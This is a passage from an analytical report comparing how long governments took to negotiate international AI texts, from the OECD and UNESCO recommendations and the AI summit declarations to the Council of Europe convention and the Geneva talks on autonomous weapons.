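| Governments comment and bargain | 1 month (to March 2019) | 9 months (to June 2021) |
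| Wait for the session that adopts the text | 2 months (to May 2019) | 5 months (to November 2021) |
| Total | 12 months | 24 months |

The experts took about as long in both organisations, although UNESCO's wrote a far longer text and ran a public consultation. UNESCO's experts could also draw on the existing OECD principles. Of the twelve extra months UNESCO needed, eight came while governments were commenting and bargaining, and three came from waiting for the General Conference. This comparison slightly understates how long governments bargained at the OECD, because government officials sat in its expert group and some of the bargaining must have happened there.

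UNESCO had more parties and a wider scope, so comparing the two recommendations alone can't show how much of the eight months each difference caused. The OECD text now has 22 paragraphs of principles and recommendations. At the pace recorded for their first session, UNESCO's 102 states would have finished a text of that length in about a week. That session may not be typical, since opening paragraphs tend to contain the definitions and statements of purpose that people care about most. Even so, the length of the text seems to have taken up more meeting time than the number of delegations did.

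The wider scope also brought in subjects on which governments disagree for reasons that have little to do with AI. UNESCO's draft had four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, with passages on gender, indigenous languages and religious traditions. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the 2024 revision, says that the OECD avoided the word "ethics" because values differ between cultures, and chose terms such as fairness and transparency instead. The post came out five years later and was promoting the OECD's own text, but the disputes at UNESCO give its explanation some support. The OECD's revisions also suggest that a narrower scope speeds up agreement, because nearly the same members who had needed a year for the whole text changed one definition much faster.

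The figure of 193 parties overstates how many states took an active part. Forty-eight commented on the draft, 70 joined the consultations and 102 attended the formal meetings. Fewer still raised objections. Nineteen paragraphs of the rapporteur's report attribute a request or a concern to a named state, and sixteen of those name Iran or Russia. The rapporteur tended to name states that asked for their position to be noted, so the count reflects which states insisted on a point rather than all those that spoke. Neither Iran nor Russia belongs to the OECD. A larger group takes longer partly because it is more likely to include a state that refuses to concede a point, and a group of 36 that included both countries might have been slow too.

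States left out of a negotiation have no say in the text. The OECD reduced this disadvantage by opening its recommendation to non-members and by passing its principles on to the G20. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted the recommendation, G20 leaders, including those of China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Welcoming a finished text is a weaker commitment than negotiating one, and none of those three countries had joined the recommendation by December 2023. UNESCO has a wider membership, but the United States was not a member in 2021 and attended the talks as an observer. By May 2024 the OECD principles had 47 adherents, including the European Union, about a quarter of the number of states that had adopted UNESCO's text.

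## The Bletchley Declaration and the summit texts that followed

The OECD and UNESCO had committees, staff and a calendar of sessions before they began work on AI, but the governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had none of these. Britain called a one-off meeting, chose the guests and the date, and led the drafting of the text the governments would adopt.

### Five months from announcement to text

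Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced on 7 June 2023 that Britain would host an AI safety summit later that year. On 24 August the government named the venue and the dates, 1 and 2 November, and on 4 September it published five objectives. The first two were a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and a process for governments to keep working together on those risks. British officials negotiated a text with the invited governments over the following weeks, but the government has not published the drafts or the date it sent out the first one.

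The declaration was adopted 147 days after Sunak announced the summit and 58 days after the September objectives gave the first public sign of what a text might cover. Sunak had promised only a meeting, so the shorter count is probably closer to the time officials spent on wording. Either way, it was much quicker than the twelve months the OECD had needed for its principles.

Bargaining over the Bletchley Declaration ended before the summit began. James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety* that Britain published the declaration on the opening day, with the backing of 28 countries and the European Union. The UK government (2023) announced the agreement in a press release that also described talks at Bletchley Park as still under way. The summit date was therefore a deadline for officials, who had to finish before their ministers arrived.

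Britain also did other work in the months before the summit. In a statement to Parliament, ministers listed consultations with hundreds of British stakeholders, efforts to get the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and a new AI Safety Institute to test models. Most of this needed no other government's consent, so it could go ahead whether or not countries agreed on the declaration.

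### What 28 countries and the EU agreed to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is about 1,100 words long and does not contain the word "shall". The participants "resolve" to work together on safe and trustworthy AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support a network of scientific research, and keep up a global dialogue. The only dated item is that they look forward to meeting again in 2024. Companies that build frontier models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and the participants "encourage" them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

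The Bletchley Declaration uses the qualifiers "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times, and the participants twice note that their approaches may depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A government that did nothing after November 2023 would be hard to accuse of breaking the declaration. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, places summit declarations in a layer of texts that supplies "vocabulary without obligation".

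The declaration established some shared vocabulary. China, the United States and the EU agreed on a description of frontier AI and agreed that its most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and accepted that developers could lose control of AI. They reached this agreement in five months, which was quick for governments that had never before endorsed a common text on these risks.

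Without the drafts, one has to infer what the negotiators left out to reach agreement. The declaration contains nothing on military uses of AI. It creates no new institution, and the participants refer five times to "existing" forums instead. They set no capability threshold at which anyone must act, and they leave each country to classify risks in its own way. Listing everyone's priorities takes less time than ranking them, and several phrases look like concessions to different governments. A "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach would have pleased London and Washington, recognition of the need for regulation suited Brussels, and "development-orientated" policies met a regular demand of China and many poorer countries.

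A second text shows more directly what the larger group could not or would not adopt. On 2 November leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives of ten AI companies, and the UK government published the result as *Safety Testing* (2023). They agreed that governments and developers should work together to test the next generation of models for dangerous capabilities. Most of the countries that had backed the declaration a day earlier, including China, India and Brazil, were not part of this group. The smaller group could agree on a more specific text, though it was also non-binding.

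Even this light form of agreement involved some legal drafting. A note at the end of the declaration defines "governments" and "countries" to include international organisations acting within their powers, which covers the EU. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, without anyone having to reopen the text or collect new approvals from the existing participants.

### Three more hosts, three more texts

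Chambers (2023) reported from Bletchley that South Korea would co-host a virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit. The Korean summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, about three weeks behind that schedule. The Paris summit followed on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The table also includes a September 2026 statement from outside the summit series.

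| Text | Date | Backers at publication | US | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | no | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | no | yes |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | about 60 countries and organisations | no | yes | no |
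| New Delhi Declaration | 21 February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | yes | yes | yes |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | no | no | no |

The leaders who adopted the Seoul Declaration represented the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed on safety testing at Bletchley. Ministers adopted a second text the next day. It covered nearly the same countries as the Bletchley Declaration, but Mexico and New Zealand joined and Brazil, China and Ireland did not, although China took part in the ministers' meeting. Both texts kept the Bletchley concern with frontier models and made innovation and inclusion goals equal to safety. The ministers also went further than Bletchley by agreeing to work out when the risk from a model becomes severe, for example because it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon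 or could evade human oversight, and to develop proposals before the Paris summit.

In Paris, the French hosts and their co-chair, India, shifted the focus of the summit statement to access to AI, open models, jobs, energy use and the concentration of the market in a few firms. One sentence commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, but the statement omitted thresholds for severe risk. China and India signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a new industry.

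The United States and the United Kingdom returned as signatories at New Delhi. The Indian hosts' declaration focuses on spreading the benefits of AI and relies largely on voluntary initiatives, such as a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of the technology. The United States signed even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

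Each host drafted a new document with a new title rather than amending an earlier one. Unlike the OECD, the summits had no standing membership that could revise earlier texts, a weakness Vabulas and Snidal expect in informal groups. Fifteen months after Bletchley, participants were again negotiating whether frontier risk was the main topic.

The public record does not show how many hours of bargaining each new text took, so the drawbacks of renegotiating are visible mainly in the work that was dropped. The clearest example is the work on thresholds. Ministers took it up in May 2024 with a deadline of February 2025, but the next host let it drop. In September 2026 another group of leaders asked for a body to convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", still without naming any. The scientific report on AI risks that Britain commissioned at Bletchley from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian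 computer scientist, survived every change of host. It appeared in an interim version for Seoul and in full editions before Paris and New Delhi. Its continuation didn't depend on the wording of each summit's declaration.

The changes of subject between summits partly reflect changes of government and mood, which would have affected a treaty too. The American presidency changed hands between Seoul and Paris, and no legal form would have made the new administration enthusiastic. But a treaty in force would have remained the starting text for the next meeting, and a government that disliked it would have had to withdraw or propose an amendment. After a summit declaration, the next host can change the subject without doing either.

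### Why the summits always produced a text

The host of a summit sets its own deadline, and the trade negotiators Fearon describes found self-imposed deadlines largely useless. The summit deadlines worked much better, in that every summit ended with a published text. One reason is that heads of government and journalists attended, so a host with nothing to publish would have had to explain the failure in front of them. The other is that less was at stake, since another host's text would replace each one within a year or so.

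The host's control of the drafting matters as much as the date. At UNESCO a single delegation could hold up a paragraph over one word. At a summit the host's officials collect comments, decide which to accept and circulate the next version. The other governments have no committee to vote on amendments. They can ask for changes, and a large country's request will carry weight, but the host decides when to stop taking requests.

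A government that dislikes a summit text can stay out, and the others can publish without it, which a strict consensus rule would not allow. This saves time by making it easier both to object and to ignore an objection. The text needs no ratification, so it is complete on the day of publication.

The drawback of this method is that important countries may not sign. France met its deadline in Paris, but the United States, which has the largest AI companies, did not sign. It isn't obvious that more time would have helped. Britain wanted stronger language on national security and the United States objected to regulation, so a draft that moved towards one might have moved away from the other, and either change could have lost the hosts some of their 60 supporters. A year later, India obtained all the important signatures with a text that committed its signatories to little.

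### The statement of September 2026

The fastest of these texts did not come from a summit. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which he had launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed 22 leaders from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Some newspapers wrongly reported 22 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the number of countries had risen to 21 a day later.

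The initiators have not said when drafting began, but public statements narrow it down. Anews's *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre said he was responding to concerns voiced by people in the AI companies. The most prominent warning was a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urging the industry to slow down. In an interview published on 16 September in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre said he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about how to answer politically, but he mentioned no text. If Amodei's essay was the trigger, the whole process took at most nine days, with five days between the first public hint and publication.

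Støre recruited some signatories by text message. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report his claim that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." By this account, Carney committed Canada to the plan within minutes, but the exchange does not show how much of the wording he had seen or whether his officials later asked for changes.

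The text helps explain the pace. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as published on the Finnish president's website, has about 240 words, less than a quarter of the length of the Bletchley Declaration. The leaders state that AI must remain under human direction and control. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that can set standards and enable verification. Unlike the Bletchley participants, the signatories do not resolve to do anything themselves, though their own governments and countries are among those they address.

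They also deliberately left open the hardest question, which was what kind of institution to create. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In a Politico interview relayed by DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb said that Finland would prefer something similar within the UN, but that the options had to stay open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN connection. Carney had his own proposal for a "technology stability" body. Leaders with different institutions in mind could all sign a sentence about exploring one, but they have yet to argue over which to choose.

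The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Neither had India, as a columnist pointed out in The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. South Korea is also missing from the published names, so no country that had hosted or co-hosted an AI summit was among the first signatories. Ten of the 20 countries, including both initiators, had not been at Bletchley in their own right, though four of the ten are EU members and the EU was there.

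Støre and Stubb had no reason to expect an early answer from Washington. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. France separately used its presidency of the UN Security Council to call a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

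Asked what such an appeal changes, Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, conceded that the question was fair and said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means it had (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws against them now.

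His point about time is hard to dismiss, because the signatories have postponed bargaining over what the institution would do, which capabilities would trigger a meeting and who would carry out the checks. The UN's procedures will not speed this up much. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, and a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the first opportunity to review their mandates comes in 2027 or 2028. Member states may put a resolution to the Assembly at any time before then. Støre said he would like the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, to take up the proposal, since both groups are smaller and more focused than the UN.

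## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe began with the question of binding rules, which the governments behind the summit texts and the September 2026 appeal put off. By the end of 2021 its preparatory committee had recommended a treaty on AI, and governments then spent more than two years working out their obligations under it.

### Seven years, stage by stage

The Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, created the preparatory committee, CAHAI, in September 2019. CAHAI included member states, observers such as the United States, Canada and Japan, and people from companies, universities and civil society, but only member states could formally make decisions. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, supported this work and asked the ministers for a binding instrument, possibly one that non-members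 could join.

In December 2020 CAHAI published a feasibility study. The committee considered a non-binding text and an update of existing treaties, but preferred a new treaty in the form of a framework convention. A framework convention sets broad principles and gives governments wide discretion in applying them, whereas an ordinary convention sets concrete obligations and can give rights to individuals and companies. The committee thought detailed obligations for AI were premature, expected more states to accept looser ones, and feared that rigid rules would obstruct innovation. It was trying to give a treaty some of the speed that declarations may gain from vague wording.

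A new committee, CAI, replaced CAHAI in January 2022. It held its first full meeting in April and received its mandate to negotiate a binding text in June. The table covers the process from 2019 to early October 2026, with durations rounded to the nearest month.

| Stage | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| CAHAI prepares the ground | September 2019 to December 2021 | 27 |
| CAI starts work, while the EU has no mandate to negotiate | December 2021 to November 2022 | 11 |
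| Delegates bargain over the text | November 2022 to March 2024 | 16 |
| The Committee of Ministers approves the text | March to May 2024 | 2 |
| Interval before the signing ceremony | May to September 2024 | 4 |
| Signatories wait for a first ratification | September 2024 to May 2026 | 20 |
| They wait for four more | since May 2026 | 5 so far |

The convention took 23 months to negotiate, counted from the mandate of June 2022 to adoption on 17 May 2024. UNESCO's non-binding recommendation took 24, so on this count the binding form made no visible difference to the speed of the talks. The comparison favors the treaty, however, because UNESCO's experts wrote their first draft within those 24 months, while CAI inherited more than two years of preparatory work. If the count starts with CAHAI, the convention took 56 months, more than twice as long as the recommendation.

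Much of the first year after the mandate passed without serious bargaining. GPPi reports that the European Commission deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's member states authorised it to negotiate in November 2022. The EU was still writing its own AI Act, and officials did not want to accept a treaty that might conflict with it. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023. The treaty's binding form probably contributed to this delay, since the Commission needed formal authorisation to negotiate a treaty for the EU. By contrast, the EU joined the Bletchley Declaration within five months of the summit's announcement.

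The text then took about a year to complete. After the first reading, the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, prepared a new version, published as the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023). It combined clauses that delegates had provisionally accepted with proposals that he and the secretariat had written. In the draft published on 18 December 2023, after the second reading, every provision was still subject to "preliminary scrutiny reservations", so no government had finally committed itself to any clause three months before the negotiations ended. The third reading closed in March 2024. On 26 March, according to letters published by the Parliamentary Assembly (2024), the ministers' secretariat sent the Assembly a draft of the convention's explanatory report. The ministers adopted the convention at their session in May.

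Governments saved time by keeping others out of the drafting. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry could attend the plenary meetings, but only states took part in the drafting group, and its documents were confidential. According to GPPi, officials justified this by citing leaks that had complicated the talks and the need for speed. Civil society groups received drafts too late to comment on them properly and often had to repeat their written comments aloud in the plenary. They still won some additions, including a duty to assess the effects of AI on human rights.

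### Companies and national security

The Council does not publish the positions that states take in treaty talks. GPPi's account of who wanted what rests mainly on seven interviews, including one with a government participant, one with a Commission official and two with members of CAI's bureau. The published drafts confirm the changes to the text but do not identify who made them.

The earliest drafts, from 2022 and early 2023, applied to AI activities by both public and private actors. They also gave people affected by an AI system specific rights, such as a right to have a human review its decisions. Neither feature appeared in the July 2023 draft or any later version.

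American negotiators had said from the start that they could accept binding rules only on public-sector use of AI. The Biden administration could instruct federal agencies and their contractors under existing law, but Congress had passed no general law on companies' use of AI, and the negotiators did not want to act before it did. They asked for an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover companies only if a state chose to include them. Canada, Japan and Britain supported them. The Commission wanted an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. This was closer to the AI Act, which binds companies directly.

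Under Article 3, every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. It can apply the convention's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change that declaration at any time.

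GPPi slightly overstates the result when it calls this a victory for the opt-in, because a state that picks the second option must still take measures to address the risks that companies create. But Article 3 sets no minimum for those measures, so another party would find it hard to show that a government had done too little.

Letting each government choose how to cover companies also ended the argument among nearly 60 delegations over a single rule, but each government now has to settle the question at home, possibly while also trying to get the treaty through parliament. The Dutch government's treaty database shows declarations from three of the 21 signatories. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies, the EU will do the same through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The remaining 18 can wait until they ratify.

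The two sides swapped positions on national security, which the United States wanted the convention to cover. Its officials argued that, because the treaty would be open to countries outside Europe, a state with a poor human rights record should not be able to join while keeping its security services outside the rules. EU member states, which had already pushed for a wide exemption in the AI Act, insisted that security was their own responsibility. The Commission received no mandate to include national security, and the Americans eventually gave way. Under Article 3, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, "with the understanding" that these activities respect international law. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

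GPPi does not report an explicit trade of concessions, but the result resembles one, since each side excluded from the treaty the subject on which it could not accept domestic obligations. Civil society groups objected to both exemptions, arguing that companies design and use most of the systems that threaten human rights and that security services would use their exemption to hide abuses.

### What the concessions bought

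The EU could concede without losing much. Its companies would have to obey the AI Act whatever the treaty contained, and its officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the convention. Many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, also thought wide membership mattered more than strict rules. In terms of Fearon's model, the EU's better and worse deals were close in value, so it had little reason to hold out. The concession mattered more for people in countries without their own AI law, where the treaty might have been the only binding rule on companies.

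Negotiators made these concessions largely to attract states outside Europe. Eleven non-member states took part in the talks, though none had a vote in the Council. Five have signed (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), but none has ratified. GPPi judged it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify under President Trump. The United States, whose objections did most to weaken the rules on companies, will therefore probably stay outside the treaty for some years, while the weaker rules apply to every state that joins.

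The concessions seem to have helped attract signatories. Britain, Canada and Japan had backed the American position, and all three signed. A government with no AI law can also join more easily when the treaty lets it decide how to deal with companies. Whether the concessions were worth making depends on how many of these states go on to ratify.

Outside assessments of the finished text have been unenthusiastic. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Gzero Media that the opt-in leaves the treaty "not especially legally binding", according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. In *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, barristers at Doughty Street Chambers found that the treaty mostly uses language of encouragement and promotion and contains few precise rights. Many articles use "shall", but often only to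 require that parties "seek to ensure" something or act "as appropriate", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. Treaties can contain vague obligations as well as precise ones, and vague ones helped this treaty reach adoption within two years of its mandate.

### One ratification in two years

Warnings about ratification began before anyone had signed the convention. In August 2024, Hersey (2024) reported for the news service MLex that a dispute in Brussels over who should sign for the EU might delay the ceremony, and that no state had yet submitted plans for the independent oversight body the convention requires. The ceremony went ahead in Vilnius on 5 September, and nine states and the EU signed.

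Eleven more states signed over the next 21 months. Albania was the latest, on 15 June 2026, and the Council of Europe (2026) then put the total at 21. No ratification besides the EU's had come to light by early October, though official records can lag slightly. The Dutch database's change log, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, records signatures and ratifications between four days and a month after they happen.

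The convention cannot enter into force without ratifications from three Council of Europe member states. This is harder to achieve than it looks, because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, more than half of the Council, and none of them has signed separately. Unless some do, the three ratifications must come from the Council's 19 other members. Of these, 15 have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Britain has the largest economy among the 15, and its government must lay the convention before Parliament before ratifying it.

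Ratification was easier for the EU than for any other signatory because it could rely on the AI Act, which was already law. Governments without such a law first have to decide whether they need one. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the EU deposited its instrument eleven months later.

The signatories have had a combined total of about 33 years since signing, and there has been one ratification. That is a rate of roughly 3 per cent a year, well below the 10 per cent assumed in the earlier calculation of ratification times. A single ratification is thin evidence, and even at 10 per cent there would be about a one in six chance of seeing so few. Three ratifications from the 15 member states that have signed would take a little over two years on average at the higher rate and about seven at the lower.

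The Council's earlier treaties on technology suggest that a treaty can start slowly and still succeed. Its data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981, entered into force in 1985, and later received 55 ratifications. Its cybercrime convention, which had the same threshold for entry into force as the AI treaty, opened in November 2001 and entered into force 31 months later, in July 2004. By early 2025 it had 76 parties.

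### Binding in form

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer in Washington, calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio. It is hard law because it is a treaty, not a recommendation or a code of ethics. Its effect so far is mainly expressive because the bodies that would make it work have not started work. Governments that sign can improve their reputation by claiming to support the first binding treaty on AI, and its broad wording does not force them to change their laws immediately.

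Jimoh's reading accurately describes the situation in September 2026, but it has less support as an explanation of why governments signed. On the day Norway signed, it declared that it would apply the main chapters to companies, which it did not have to do and which would be an odd choice for a government that only wanted the credit. The cybercrime convention was also not in force two years after it opened for signature, and few people now think of it as symbolic. Jimoh's reading would be stronger if the AI convention were still not in force in the middle of 2029, by which time it would have taken as long as the data protection convention did.

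Portfolio adds a reason why some governments may prefer to wait. Entry into force would start a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined. The Conference could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the convention and monitor how parties carry it out, and over time it could develop shared expectations that limit a government's options. A government worried about competitors that accept no such scrutiny has some reason to sign but delay ratification. Governments also have an incentive to ratify early, because the first states to do so will write the Conference's rules of procedure, by consensus, within a year of entry into force.

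With no new ratifications by the end of September 2026, the convention can't enter into force before 1 February 2027. Until it does, people harmed by an AI system cannot rely on its promise of effective remedies. Parties then have two years from joining to send their first report on what they have done, so the earliest reports could come as late as February 2029, nearly five years after adoption.

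Slow ratification also shuts out states that did not take part in the talks. Under Article 31, the Committee of Ministers can invite them to join only after the convention has entered into force, and only with the consent of all the parties. GPPi lists Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea among the countries that have shown interest in the Council's work on AI. Most of the world still cannot join, even though negotiators weakened the text to attract a wide membership.

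The wait does less harm to the text itself. Its drafters wrote principles about the effects of AI instead of rules about particular kinds of system, so new models don't make it obsolete as they might make a technical standard. But GPPi notes that governments now talk more about competitiveness and national security than they did when the talks began, and this makes ratification harder. Every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect, since Article 28 contains no opt-out procedure.

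Signature alone gives states a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose and ministries a reason to start checking their laws. But the most practical work so far has come from a non-binding companion text, HUDERIA, which CAI published in November 2024. It is a method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Any state can use it, whether or not it has signed the convention. A training course in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries, more countries than have signed. Because the method needed no ratification, officials could try it out while the treaty had no legal force.

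The Committee of Ministers has also kept adopting recommendations. A Russian-language post on the platform MirTesen, a weak source, dates the committee's recommendation on AI literacy, CM/Rec(2026)12, to 4 September 2026, nearly two years after the convention opened for signature. The post gives no starting date for the drafting, so the negotiating times can't be compared. The recommendation was complete once the ministers adopted it, but the convention they had adopted 27 months earlier still needed four ratifications.

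## Military AI: treaty talks in Geneva and quicker political statements

The Council of Europe left national defence out of its AI convention, and the Bletchley Declaration does not mention military uses. Governments have dealt with military AI separately, through several kinds of agreement. They have spent twelve years in Geneva on talks that might lead to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, the United States collected endorsements for its own political declaration, and American and Chinese presidents twice reached one-sentence understandings. All these efforts concern how far people must stay in control of weapons and decisions that rely on AI, so comparing them gives some idea of how the form of an agreement affects its timing when the subject is roughly the same.

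### Twelve years of talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its parties, now 128 states, can regulate more weapons by adding protocols. Since 2014 they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

In December 2016 the parties created a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). The group's August 2018 meeting produced more than 20 non-binding principles and recommendations, and in 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Although the principles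 are short and non-binding, they came five years after the first meeting on the subject and almost three years after the parties created the expert group. The OECD also adopted its AI principles in 2019, after twelve months of work.

At the next review conference, in December 2021, the parties could agree only to reaffirm the 2019 principles and send the subject back to the experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Switzerland's ambassador, Felix Baumann, warned that technology might advance faster than the talks, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported.

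On 5 October 2023, the Russian news agency TASS reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly called on governments to start negotiating a binding instrument and to finish by 2026. Six weeks later the CCW's parties gave the experts a weaker task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding, and to report to the review conference in late 2026. According to the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement by the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, the parties had asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

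The group finished on 4 September 2026. The elements cover what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, how people must exercise judgement and control over one, how to reduce the risks throughout its life, and who is accountable for its use. In den Bosch called this a "monumental result" when he presented it to a preparatory meeting, according to a machine-made transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations.

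The review conference met from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it open negotiations. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The experts will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding text remained possible. The parties had not started negotiating a treaty by the deadline for concluding one.

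### How a few states set the pace

CCW parties decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch (2025), in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'*, named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that had most often used the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Switzerland also complained in 2021 that some countries were abusing the rule.

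The consensus rule applies to every new task for the experts as well as to the final text, so the wording of each task is limited to what the most reluctant government will accept. The 2023 mandate left the legal nature of the outcome open, which let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft but put off their main disagreement for three years.

Consensus affects the calendar too. The group met formally for ten days a year, thirty days in all, or six working weeks. UNESCO's delegates held 22 days of formal and informal meetings in two months. Thirty days understates the group's work, because In den Bosch also held many informal consultations, but much of the 34 months between the mandate and the agreed elements was still time between sessions. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025, which fixed the dates for 2026, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's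 *CCW Report*.

The experts also worked on the understanding, stated in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph provisionally for two years and reopen it in the last week, when the others stood to lose three years of work if it refused to agree. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which the delegate did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that campaigners blamed the United States, Russia and their allies for trying to weaken the text.

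In November Russia used the rule before the conference had an agenda. It objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, which halted the first day before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) cited diplomats as saying that Russian objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings. The last night's talks ran past four in the morning, and the Greek site InfoCom described negotiators spending hours on a few words. The parties also did not review how states were carrying out the existing convention, which Nakamitsu regretted.

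Fearon's model of bargaining does not quite fit Russia's conduct, because it assumes that both sides want a deal. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on these weapons. A government that wants no agreement loses little or nothing from delay. Delay hurts the states that do want a treaty, which gives them reason to accept a weak mandate to keep the talks going.

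Consensus among 128 parties is hard to reach even without a determined opponent. If each party had a one per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, at least one would object about 72 per cent of the time. In Geneva, however, most objections come from the same few governments, for which the consensus rule works as a standing veto.

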